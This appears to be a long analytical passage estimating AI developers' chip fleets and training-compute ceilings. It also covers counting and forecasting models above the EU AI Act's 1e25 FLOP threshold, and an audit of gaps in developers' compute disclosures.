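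The fleet estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so one megawatt runs 688 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so one megawatt of GB200s equals 1,211 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have powered 1.3 million H100-equivalents if the fleet were all H100s and 2.3 million if it were all GB200s.

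Epoch also allows for rounding errors of up to 50 megawatts either way in the published figures, which is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 one. A bigger doubt is whether OpenAI meant the power of its computing equipment or of whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant whole buildings, in which case the equipment's power would be the published figure divided by 1.1 to 1.7. This is why OpenAI's interval extends further below the median than above it on a logarithmic scale.

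OpenAI's reported cloud spending provides a check on the estimates from power. From spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, Epoch estimates a fleet of 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, with 506,000 from spending of $6.8 billion and 384,000 from power. If the fleet grew smoothly between the year-end estimates from power, OpenAI paid about $2.07 per H100-equivalent hour in 2025 but $3.62 in 2024, when one-year rentals of H100s cost little more than $2 an hour. Either the 2024 spending covered more than chips, or the fleet was larger than estimated from power for at least part of the year. Epoch prefers the power figure because OpenAI disclosed it directly for that date.

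The main evidence for Anthropic is an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's power at 1.4 GW. Epoch widens this to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW because OpenAI may have been biased or badly informed. Epoch also assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computation per watt than the rest of the fleet, used about half the power. Raising their share of power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.30 to 1.11 million. Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill is harder to reconcile with the memo, because Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI but had about 75% as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

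Epoch says that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", which seems reasonable even though the intervals for their fleets overlap. If the errors were independent and followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there would be about an 8% chance that Anthropic had the larger fleet. But both power figures come from OpenAI, so a shared mistake, such as quoting the power of whole buildings, would largely cancel in the comparison. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money by then.

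### How Google and Meta share out their chips

Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, probably, but rents many of them to other companies and uses others for its own products. Epoch estimates DeepMind's part in three steps:

- 4.98 million H100-equivalents owned × 0.69 installed and running = 3.42 million
- half for Google Cloud × 35% for DeepMind + half for internal use × 57% for DeepMind = 46%
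- 3.42 million × 46% = 1.58 million

Only the even split between cloud and internal use comes from Google's finance chief. The 35% and 57% are guesses based on indirect evidence, such as Google's research spending and the size of its competitors' businesses. DeepMind's part of the cloud half is the computing that serves its Gemini models to businesses.

If the errors are independent, uncertainty about DeepMind's overall share, which has a 90% interval from 32% to 67%, accounts for 63% of the variance in the final estimate. The installed fraction accounts for another quarter and the number of chips Google owns for only 12%, so better sales data would hardly narrow the final estimate's interval. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing, which is hard to reconcile with the even split once consumer use of Gemini is added.

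Meta also splits its chips between its AI laboratory and other uses. It owned about 2.31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.72 million were running. Many of these ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch estimates that the AI laboratory had between 33% and 80% of the running chips, a range it calls "pretty rough". It also adds about 91,000 rented chips, with a 25% chance that Meta was not yet renting any.

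SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has given chip counts for both. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second group of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 was already running on 31 December. Epoch's documentation gives a median of 635,000, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000. The median is close to the one in Epoch's launch post, but the upper limits differ by 12%, so even this interval depends on which version of the model a reader uses.

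### A ceiling for one training run

A fleet estimate becomes a limit on training compute through the hardware formula. For OpenAI's 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, used entirely for one run of 100 days at 40% utilization, the calculation is:

- 386,000 chips × 100 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 3.3e12 chip-seconds
- 3.3e12 chip-seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s peak speed = 3.3e27 FLOP at full speed
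- 3.3e27 FLOP × 0.40 utilization = 1.3e27 FLOP

The 90% interval for the fleet, 276,000 to 485,000, implies a ceiling between 9.4e26 and 1.7e27 FLOP. By the same calculation, the laboratories' end-2025 fleets could have performed from 2.1e27 FLOP (SpaceXAI) to 6.0e27 FLOP (OpenAI).

The ceiling depends on the assumed run length, utilization and number format. A 165-day run at 50% utilization would have reached 2.7e27 FLOP. The calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed, and 8-bit arithmetic would double the result.

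Two other factors lower the ceiling. OpenAI's fleet nearly quadrupled during 2024, so if it grew smoothly, its average size over the last 100 days was 84% of the year-end number, which reduces the ceiling to 1.1e27 FLOP. A large run also needs fast connections between its chips, and a fleet may be spread over many sites. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest known campus, in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of its fleet. A run confined to that campus could have reached 1.6e27 FLOP in 100 days, compared with 4.1e27 for the whole fleet.

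The laboratories also differ in how freely they could reassign their chips. Epoch leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Epoch does include similar chips at Anthropic's cloud partners, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. Anthropic may not be able to use those chips for training, so its ceiling is probably a little too high.

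### The share that a final run takes

No company stops serving its users and cancels all its experiments for 100 days. The ceiling of 1.3e27 FLOP becomes an estimate only after somebody assumes what share of the fleet the final run used. Three earlier runs give an idea of the possible shares:

| Run | Chips | Fleet at about that time | Share | The same share of OpenAI's ceiling, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
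| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 32,000 | 248,000 | 13% | 1.7e26 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 63,000 | 210,000 | 30% | 4.0e26 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 100,000 | 203,000 | 49% | 6.5e26 |

The fleet sizes for Meta and xAI are Epoch's estimates for the end of 2024. OpenAI's is interpolated to July 2024, the middle of the probable training period. The shares are rough. Epoch's interval for Meta's fleet alone gives Behemoth a share between 7% and 26%. Still, the shares differ by almost a factor of four, and the company with the smallest of the three fleets used the largest share of its chips.

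A ceiling is most useful for a company like xAI, whose chip fleet at the end of 2024 could have performed 6.9e26 FLOP in 100 days, only 1.4 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. For OpenAI, the ceiling is five times the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, so it does little to show which of the lower figures is right.

Suppose the share is uncertain by a factor of two either way, and the fleet and utilization each by a factor of 1.3, all at the 90% level. If the errors are independent, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2.2, and the share contributes over three quarters of the variance. Better chip counts would therefore make the ceiling more precise but improve the estimate only slightly.

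### Published accounts from MiniMax and Z.ai

Company accounts are another way to find the share. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models that each company released. They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development months before its release.

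They had estimates in FLOP for most of the training runs and converted these to dollars with the hardware formula and a price per chip-hour. They used the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, which is 989e12 FLOP/s like the H100's, except for one model that MiniMax trained in 8-bit arithmetic. The simulation drew 50,000 times from log-normal distributions for pre-training utilization and price, with 80% ranges of 15–35% and $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. A pre-training run of 1e24 FLOP costs $2.6 million at the geometric midpoints of these ranges, $1.2 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% utilization and $3.00 per chip-hour.

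| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |

Denain and Wu give no intervals for these three shares in their text. They give one only for MiniMax without its Hailuo video models, whose share is 12.2% with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, or a factor of 1.9 either way. The input ranges for price and utilization alone combine to a similar factor, 2.0 at the 90% level. The decimal places in the three shares mean little, because if the same factor of 1.9 applied, Z.ai's share would lie between about 6% and 24% and MiniMax's between about 12% and 43%.

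An error in the assumed price would shift both Chinese companies' shares in the same direction, so the comparison is more reliable than either share. But MiniMax's higher share depends on one model, Hailuo 02, whose size is a guess. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million, with an interval from $5 million to $51 million, and call this about 40% of MiniMax's training total. That doesn't quite fit their other figures, because 22.6% of $141 million is $32 million, and $18 million is more than half of that. Leaving Hailuo out brings MiniMax level with Z.ai, but it also understates the share for the remaining models, since the $141 million still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research.

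### Whether the shares carry over

Denain and Wu consider three data points too few to establish whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. Such companies might do so because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's despite a budget less than a twentieth as large.

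Z.ai's share may also be too high, because the company reports what it paid outside providers for research compute but gives no separate figure for research on its own hardware. Including that research would raise the total and make the final runs a smaller share of it. OpenAI's figure covers 2024, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, and the company may have divided its budget differently since.

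A run's share of spending also differs from its share of operations. If experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs, a final run with 10% of the spending performs 18% of the FLOP. A run's share of a year's budget also differs from the share of the fleet it uses while it lasts. GPT-4.5 probably occupied about 30% of OpenAI's chips for a third of the year, or about 10% of the year's chip-hours.

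Despite these differences, the shares allow a rough estimate of the compute OpenAI used for final training runs in 2025. If its fleet grew smoothly, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilization could have performed 1.1e28 FLOP over the year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. If a tenth of the research half went to final runs, those runs used about 5.6e26 FLOP in total. Shares of 5% and 23% would give 2.8e26 and 1.3e27 FLOP.

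Epoch's median for GPT-5, 5e25 FLOP, is less than a tenth of the central figure. The two figures may still be consistent, because OpenAI trained other models that year and reinforcement learning gets fewer operations from each chip-hour. The share for final runs may also have fallen well below a tenth. The accounts of two smaller companies are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Adding up the known runs

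One study estimated AI companies' compute by adding up their training runs in Epoch's database, to find out how readily the companies replace researchers with compute when compute becomes cheaper. A critic objected that this method produces large underestimates. For OpenAI, it gave about 4e25 FLOP of training and 1.3e25 FLOP of research in 2023 and 2024. That much research compute would have cost around $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, over 30 times as much.

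The critic also wondered how OpenAI had used $3 billion of training compute in 2024, enough to train fifty models the size of GPT-4. He suspected that much of it went to experiments. Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's budget supports him, since it assigns nine tenths to something other than final training runs.

The fleet estimate leads to the same conclusion without using prices. OpenAI's chips could have performed about 2.7e27 FLOP during 2024 at 40% utilization, so 4e25 FLOP of known training would be 1.5% of one year's capacity. Adding the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 raises the known share to about 11%. One missing model can therefore change the total severalfold, and even a complete list of released models would omit experiments, abandoned runs and inference.

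A defender of the study replied that the underestimate need not affect its conclusion. The study fitted a line relating the logarithm of compute per researcher to the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute. If true compute is *q* times the recorded figure, correcting it adds ln *q* to the logarithm of compute per researcher, which moves the line up or down but leaves its slope unchanged.

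This works only if *q* is unrelated to the ratio of wages to compute prices. The assumption is doubtful, because compute has become cheaper over the same years in which developers have become more secretive. If the hidden part grew as compute got cheaper, the recorded figures would rise too slowly and the fitted slope would be too low. The defender accepted that the objection should make readers less certain of the estimates. The reply does not help readers estimate the total itself, which depends on the unknown *q*.

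### Spending in 2026

Anthropic's spending has grown quickly since these fleet estimates. According to figures published in Epoch AI's *Publications* in November 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's reported cloud bill rose almost sixfold in 2024 but only 2.7-fold in 2025.

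Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the $5.93 billion, as at the three companies above, they cost $570 million to $1.34 billion. At $2.00 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that would buy 4e26 to 9.5e26 FLOP, shared among all the models Anthropic was training.

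The price is the least reliable part of any such conversion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to meet demand in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Epoch assumes that Meta paid about $1.34 per H100-equivalent hour on its long contracts of 2025, but Google has agreed to pay SpaceX probably about $4.50. Google's price is $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which are probably equivalent to 280,000 H100s.

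At Meta's price, $10 billion would rent 3.4 million H100-equivalents for a quarter, but only 1.0 million at Google's. At 40% utilization for the whole quarter, the larger fleet could perform 1.1e28 FLOP and the smaller 3.2e27.

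## Counting the models above a legal compute threshold

The EU imposes legal duties on providers of models whose estimated training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The July 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

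### What a provider has to estimate

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider estimates training compute before the main training run begins, because it has to allocate chips in advance and can calculate the total from that plan. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep checking its actual compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. A provider whose estimate is above the threshold reports the figure in its notification to two significant digits, such as 2.3e25, and explains the method and any approximations.

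The provider may use any method, as long as, in its own "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The guidelines don't attach a probability to this margin, so it isn't clear how often, if ever, an honest provider may exceed it. A reported 2.3e25 would cover a range of 1.6e25 to 3.0e25. Any estimate between about 7.7e24 and 1.4e25 is compatible with a true value on either side of the threshold.

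The total should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are public. Compute for failed experiments, safety tests, reward models and training a parent model for distillation doesn't count, although Casper and colleagues would include the parent model. An operation counts the same in any number format, as in Epoch's estimates.

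These rules are the European Commission's reading of the Act, and its *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

### From intervals to an expected count

An outsider counting the models above a threshold can convert each model's estimate and interval into a probability of exceeding the line. Suppose a model's median estimate is 5e25 FLOP, the threshold is 1e26, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The threshold is log10(2) = 0.301 orders of magnitude above the median. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, which gives:

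- Factor of 3: the standard deviation is 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.290, so the threshold is 1.04 standard deviations away and the probability is 15%.
- Factor of 10: the standard deviation is 1 / 1.645 = 0.608, so the threshold is 0.50 standard deviations away and the probability is 31%.

The expected count is the sum of these probabilities. Ten such models with the narrower interval would add 1.5 to the count, even though none has a median above the threshold. The sum is still valid if the errors in the estimates are correlated, but the spread around it changes.

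Epoch AI's list of models estimated at 1e25 FLOP or more shows how much this matters. It has 33 entries, of which 25 have a compute value. Giving every value the same interval, as an illustration, changes the count as follows:

| 90% interval for each model | Expected number above 1e25 | Expected number above 1e26 |
|---|---|---|
| None, values treated as exact | 25 | 2 |
| Factor of 3 either way | 21 | 2.9 |
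| Factor of 10 either way | 18 | 5.4 |

Uncertainty lowers the count at 1e25 because the list leaves out models with estimates below that line. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below 1e25 but can't rule out being above it. Those 22 would offset the four models lost with factor-of-three intervals if each had about an 18% chance of exceeding the line. Uncertainty raises the count at 1e26 because 23 of the 25 values are below that line and two are above.

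If the errors were independent, the count of 21 would have a 90% interval from about 18 to 24. Shared errors could move the count much further. Several of the values come from test scores, a method that tends to overestimate compute. If all 25 values were double the true figures, nine models would drop below 1e25, leaving 16. Six models have values between 1.0e25 and 1.2e25, where even a provider whose own estimate has a 30% margin of error might be unsure whether its model is above the threshold.

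### Why errors inflate the count

There are usually more small models than large ones, so more lie just below a high threshold than just above it. Estimation errors therefore tend to inflate the count above the threshold, even when individual estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose 40 models used between 5e25 and 1e26 FLOP and 20 used between 1e26 and 2e26. If errors put a quarter of each group on the wrong side of 1e26, ten models are wrongly counted as above it and five as below it, so the count above rises from 20 to 25.

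The size of the effect depends on how fast the number of models falls as compute rises. If it falls tenfold for each order of magnitude, errors with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude multiply the count by

e^((2.303 × σ)² / 2),

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of ten. Errors of a factor of three at the 90% level inflate the count by 25%, and errors of a factor of ten inflate it 2.7 times. Epoch's list falls a little more steeply than tenfold, from 25 models to two.

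Counting the estimates above the threshold already inflates the count in this way. Adding up probabilities can inflate it further, because it spreads out estimates that errors have already spread. The expected count of 5.4 in the table is therefore probably too high, even if the intervals are the right width.

The remedy is to account for the larger number of smaller models before computing each probability. If the number of models falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, and estimates have an error of a factor of three, a raw estimate of 5e25 is more likely to be a smaller model overestimated than a larger one underestimated. The adjustment lowers the median to 3.2e25 and the probability of exceeding 1e26 from 15% to 4%. Estimators who have already considered how common such large models are should not adjust again.

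### Forecasting from the total supply of compute

Two forecasts from spring 2025 went beyond existing models to predict how many would pass each threshold in later years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, worked from the total compute available. They included 1e26 FLOP because the Biden administration had used it in an export-control framework issued in its last days. Their simulation has five steps:

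1. Project the total compute used for AI. They combined an earlier forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth with the 6.3-fold growth of training compute in Epoch's database, giving the first three times the weight: 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Give the largest model of the year between about 5% and 50% of that training compute.
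4. Divide the training compute among models by size. In the middle case, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90%, the next order of magnitude gets 9%, and so on.
5. Draw models at random in each size range until its compute runs out, then count those above the threshold.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different growth rates, shares and allocations. A rough version for 2025 starts from the 1.35e26 FLOP of training they found for 2023 and uses 16%, the logarithmic midpoint, for the largest model:

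- 1.35e26 FLOP × 4.1² = 2.3e27 FLOP of training in 2025
- 2.3e27 FLOP × 16% = 3.6e26 FLOP for the largest model
- 2.3e27 FLOP × 90% = 2.0e27 FLOP for models between 3.6e25 and 3.6e26

If the models in that range are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their average is 1.4e26 FLOP, so there is enough compute for 14 or 15 of them. About eight would exceed 1e26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2025 is seven.

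The count depends strongly on the largest model's share of total compute. If that share were 5%, the largest model would use only 1.1e26 FLOP. The same total would then train about 46 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but only two or three would exceed 1e26 FLOP.

The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 1e26 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. At the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, the median is 165, with an interval from 103 to 306.

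Kumar and Manning also ran the simulation for 2020 to 2023, and all twelve recorded counts fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast. That seems generous, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested, and four of the twelve counts were zeros that every simulation got right.

### Forecasting from the largest training run

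Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the largest training run, estimating its compute by multiplying the money invested in hardware by the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. For early 2025, $3 billion at about $34,000 per H100, including servers and networking, buys 88,000 chips. They perform 3.8e26 FLOP in 100 days at half their peak 16-bit speed, which is close to Epoch's estimate for Grok 3.

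Epoch then estimates the compute of the year's other models relative to the largest one, using the distribution of compute among models from 2010 to 2024. It adjusts this distribution to match an assumed number of models within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it samples as many models from the distribution as it expects developers to release that year and counts those above the threshold.

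Three of the inputs differ between its scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which covers uncertainty in hardware prices and performance, the length of training runs, and the distribution of compute among models. The distribution matters most. Using the distribution from one unusual year instead of the average can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

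Epoch tested a simpler version of the method, which extended the trend in training compute without modelling investment. With data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These results support using the method to predict a few years ahead, but they don't test the investment assumptions that distinguish the scenarios.

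### What scenarios capture that intervals do not

Epoch's intervals describe how the count could vary if investment and the number of developers follow a given path, while its scenarios cover different paths. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, find progress disappointing and stop increasing their investment, and only one or two developers keep up with the largest runs. These changes would probably happen together for the same reason. If an analyst drew the three inputs independently, few draws would have low values for all three.

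Kumar and Manning's interval almost entirely excludes this kind of break. They drew the annual growth factor from a normal distribution with a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 90% of the draws lie between about 3.3 and 4.9. If investment stopped growing, better hardware and longer runs alone would multiply the largest run's compute by perhaps 1.5 a year, a value the simulation would almost never draw. But the simulation varies the share of compute that goes to the largest model, a form of concentration that Epoch covers in the scenarios instead. Analysts therefore have some choice about which uncertainties to put in an interval and which to treat as scenarios.

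Forecasters can also check whether a whole scenario is feasible. Epoch added up the electricity that all the models in each scenario would need and found the first versions implausible for 2030, so it lowered the largest investment in two of them. The median scenario now assumes $200 billion, about a third less than before, and the aggressive one assumes $1 trillion, half the original figure.

The disadvantage is that the scenarios, like any unweighted ensemble, have no probabilities. Epoch describes the lowest and highest scenarios as plausible extremes and says that the combination of assumptions in the conservative one isn't necessarily likely. A regulator deciding how many staff to hire can plan for 61, 235 or 528 models, but can't tell from these numbers how likely it is that planning for 300 models would be enough.

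### Comparing the two forecasts by date

Kumar and Manning's 81 models "by 2028" look almost identical to the 80 that Epoch gives for the same year. But Kumar and Manning count to the end of the year, while Epoch appears to count to its start. With the dates aligned, the forecasts for 1e26 FLOP are:

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
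| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | About 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | Not stated |
| 2029 | Not forecast | 235 |

The forecasts are close for 2026, but by the end of 2027 Epoch's is 1.7 times Kumar and Manning's and near the top of their interval. One reason is that Kumar and Manning assign less compute to training from 2027. They also use a growth rate of 4.1 a year, lower than the 4.6 that Epoch uses for the largest run.

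Both teams fitted their models to Epoch AI's database of notable models and so share its gaps, which means their early agreement is not independent confirmation. Kumar and Manning say their intervals don't include the effect of those gaps, and suggest planning around the whole interval as a partial safeguard.

### The notability filter and the missing values

A model enters the notable database if it meets at least one of five criteria: more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, or clear historical importance. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 1e23 FLOP. Of these, 156 counted as notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A forecast based on those 84 could miss about three quarters of the models at that level.

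The filter should matter much less at higher thresholds. At Denain and Wu's midpoint of $2.6 million per 1e24 FLOP, a model trained with 1e23 FLOP costs about $260,000, well below the cost criterion, but one trained with 1e25 FLOP costs $26 million and qualifies on cost alone. Epoch's staff still have to hear of the model and learn enough to estimate its compute. That may become harder by 2030, when their median forecast is for hundreds of models above 1e26 FLOP.

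Missing compute values are the bigger problem near the frontier. Epoch had compute values for 44 of the 70 notable base models in 2023, or 63%. It based its forecast on the models with compute values, whose number had grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for all notable base models. If both trends continued, Epoch would have compute values for 61 of 88 models in 2025 and 140 of 155 in 2030. Epoch concludes that basing the forecast on all notable models would make relatively little difference.

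But the two trends come close together only because the share of models with a compute value rises from 63% to 90%. That rise is hard to believe when Epoch reports that the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, partly because leading developers are disclosing less. If the share stayed at 63%, 155 notable models would include about 98 with values, and a count limited to those would fall well short of the projected 140.

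### The counts so far

Epoch AI's list of 33 models is the latest published count that can be compared with these forecasts. In November 2026, it still ended with models from about mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the number of models above 1e25 FLOP are 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, so 33 is about what their forecasts imply for mid-2025. Comparing it with the 45 forecast for the end of 2025, or the 77 forecast for the end of 2026, would show a shortfall only because the list is out of date.

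Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are the two models on the list with values above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch's separate estimate for Grok 4 adds a third, and GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if the estimate from its hardware is right. That count is roughly on course for seven by the end of 2025, but it is little evidence for or against either method because both teams had published their forecasts only a few months earlier.

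Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 1e25 FLOP in the coming months. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's medians, which imply 32 new models above the threshold during the year, but "tens" would be consistent with a wide range of forecasts.

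If a later count does fall short, missing estimates could well be the reason. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list have no compute value, and all eight are closed models from OpenAI and Google, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch is confident enough to place them above 1e25 but can't say how far above. Counting only the recorded values above 1e26 therefore treats all eight as below it. If each had a 20% chance of exceeding 1e26, they would add 1.6 models on average to a count of two. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that Epoch's chart shows only models with estimates, so counting the points on the chart also leaves these models out.

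A fall in disclosure could make a correct forecast look wrong, and readers might conclude that investment had stalled. Suppose the share of models with a compute value fell to half of what it was when the teams made their forecasts. A share that low would not be extreme, given that Costa found a figure for only eight of 27 closed systems. The 24 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026 would appear as 12, at the very bottom of their interval. The 30 that Epoch forecast would appear as 15, closer to the conservative scenario's figure of about ten than to the median.

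The forecasts are possible with the available hardware, but that doesn't settle the matter. Thirty runs of exactly 1e26 FLOP would take 3e27 FLOP, about 4% of what the five American laboratories' end-2025 fleets could perform in a year at 40% utilization. Most runs above the threshold would be larger, but 4% leaves plenty of room for that. A better test would be to count the major new models from the leading developers, whether or not they have a compute value. If releases continued at the expected rate while recorded values became scarcer, missing estimates would be the more likely explanation.

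The count also has to use the same definition as the forecast. Epoch's forecast treats all models built on one base as a single model, so DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count once. But its list includes o1 and o3 separately, although both may be built on a model already listed. Like the forecast, the European Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model. Another company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission's total will also differ because the Act covers only models on the EU market.

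### Moving the threshold

The growing counts have led to calls for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. The European Commission acknowledges that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

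Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run's compute, with no clear growth between 2025 and 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, though the 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run's compute would make every provider's legal position depend on one company's figure, which may be undisclosed. Reconstructions of Grok 4's compute range from 3.7e26 to 8e26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of it could be anywhere from 3.7e25 to 8e25 FLOP. Six models on Epoch's list fall between those figures. The regulator could require the company with the largest run to report its total, but under the current 30% margin, even a reported 5e26 FLOP would leave the threshold between 3.5e25 and 6.5e25 FLOP.

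## Sixty-two AI systems and the gaps in what their developers report

Counts and trends can use only models with a compute value. Costa's audit examines which models lack one. Costa had intended to forecast AI capabilities from training compute but found too few systems with measurements of both, so instead audited the public record as of 12 August 2026.

Costa's main measure of capability is the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. The audit's totals imply the following overlap:

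| | Closed | Open-weight | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute value and time horizon | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Compute value only | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 27 | 35 | 62 |

Only seven systems have both a compute value and a time horizon, and those seven were released close together. The 19 closed systems without a compute value include every closed release of 2026 in the sample.

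Costa took most of the audit's compute values from Epoch AI's database and a series derived from it, which include outside estimates as well as developers' own figures. A missing value therefore usually means that neither the developer nor an outside estimator had published one. This helps explain why values are more often missing for closed systems than for open-weight ones. Anyone can read an open-weight model's parameter count from its published files, so an estimator needs only the number of training tokens to calculate compute.

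The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its sample is curated. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the planned analysis. Some open-weight systems may be in the sample because they had a compute value, and some closed ones because they had a time horizon, which would exaggerate the split between open-weight and closed systems. Costa also lists four known systems that the sample omits and warns that the list may be incomplete. Compute values exist for 69% of the audit's systems but only 38% of the models in Epoch's full database, so the audit's percentages don't apply to AI models in general. The broad pattern agrees with Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, where all eight entries without a compute value are closed.

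### Why a value is missing

An analyst's options for handling a gap depend on its cause. Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the system, as when a computer fault deletes 19 records. In that case, analysts can ignore the gaps and lose only precision. But all 19 gaps among Costa's 62 systems are in the closed group. If they had fallen at random, about eight would be there, and the chance of all 19 landing there is about one in two billion. Even allowing for how Costa chose the sample, it is not credible that the gaps are random.

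Values are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on things the record contains, such as the developer, the release date and whether the weights are open. Suppose closed developers withhold half of their compute figures in a given year, regardless of their size. The closed systems with figures then resemble those without, and an analyst can use the known figures to estimate the rest. Costa's sample has no compute figures for closed releases from 2026, so an analyst would have to extrapolate from earlier years or from open-weight systems, even if the values were missing at random.

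Values are *missing not at random* if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. A developer might withhold a large compute total because competitors would learn from it how much the company was prepared to spend. It might also withhold a small one. For example, if GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI may have preferred not to advertise that.

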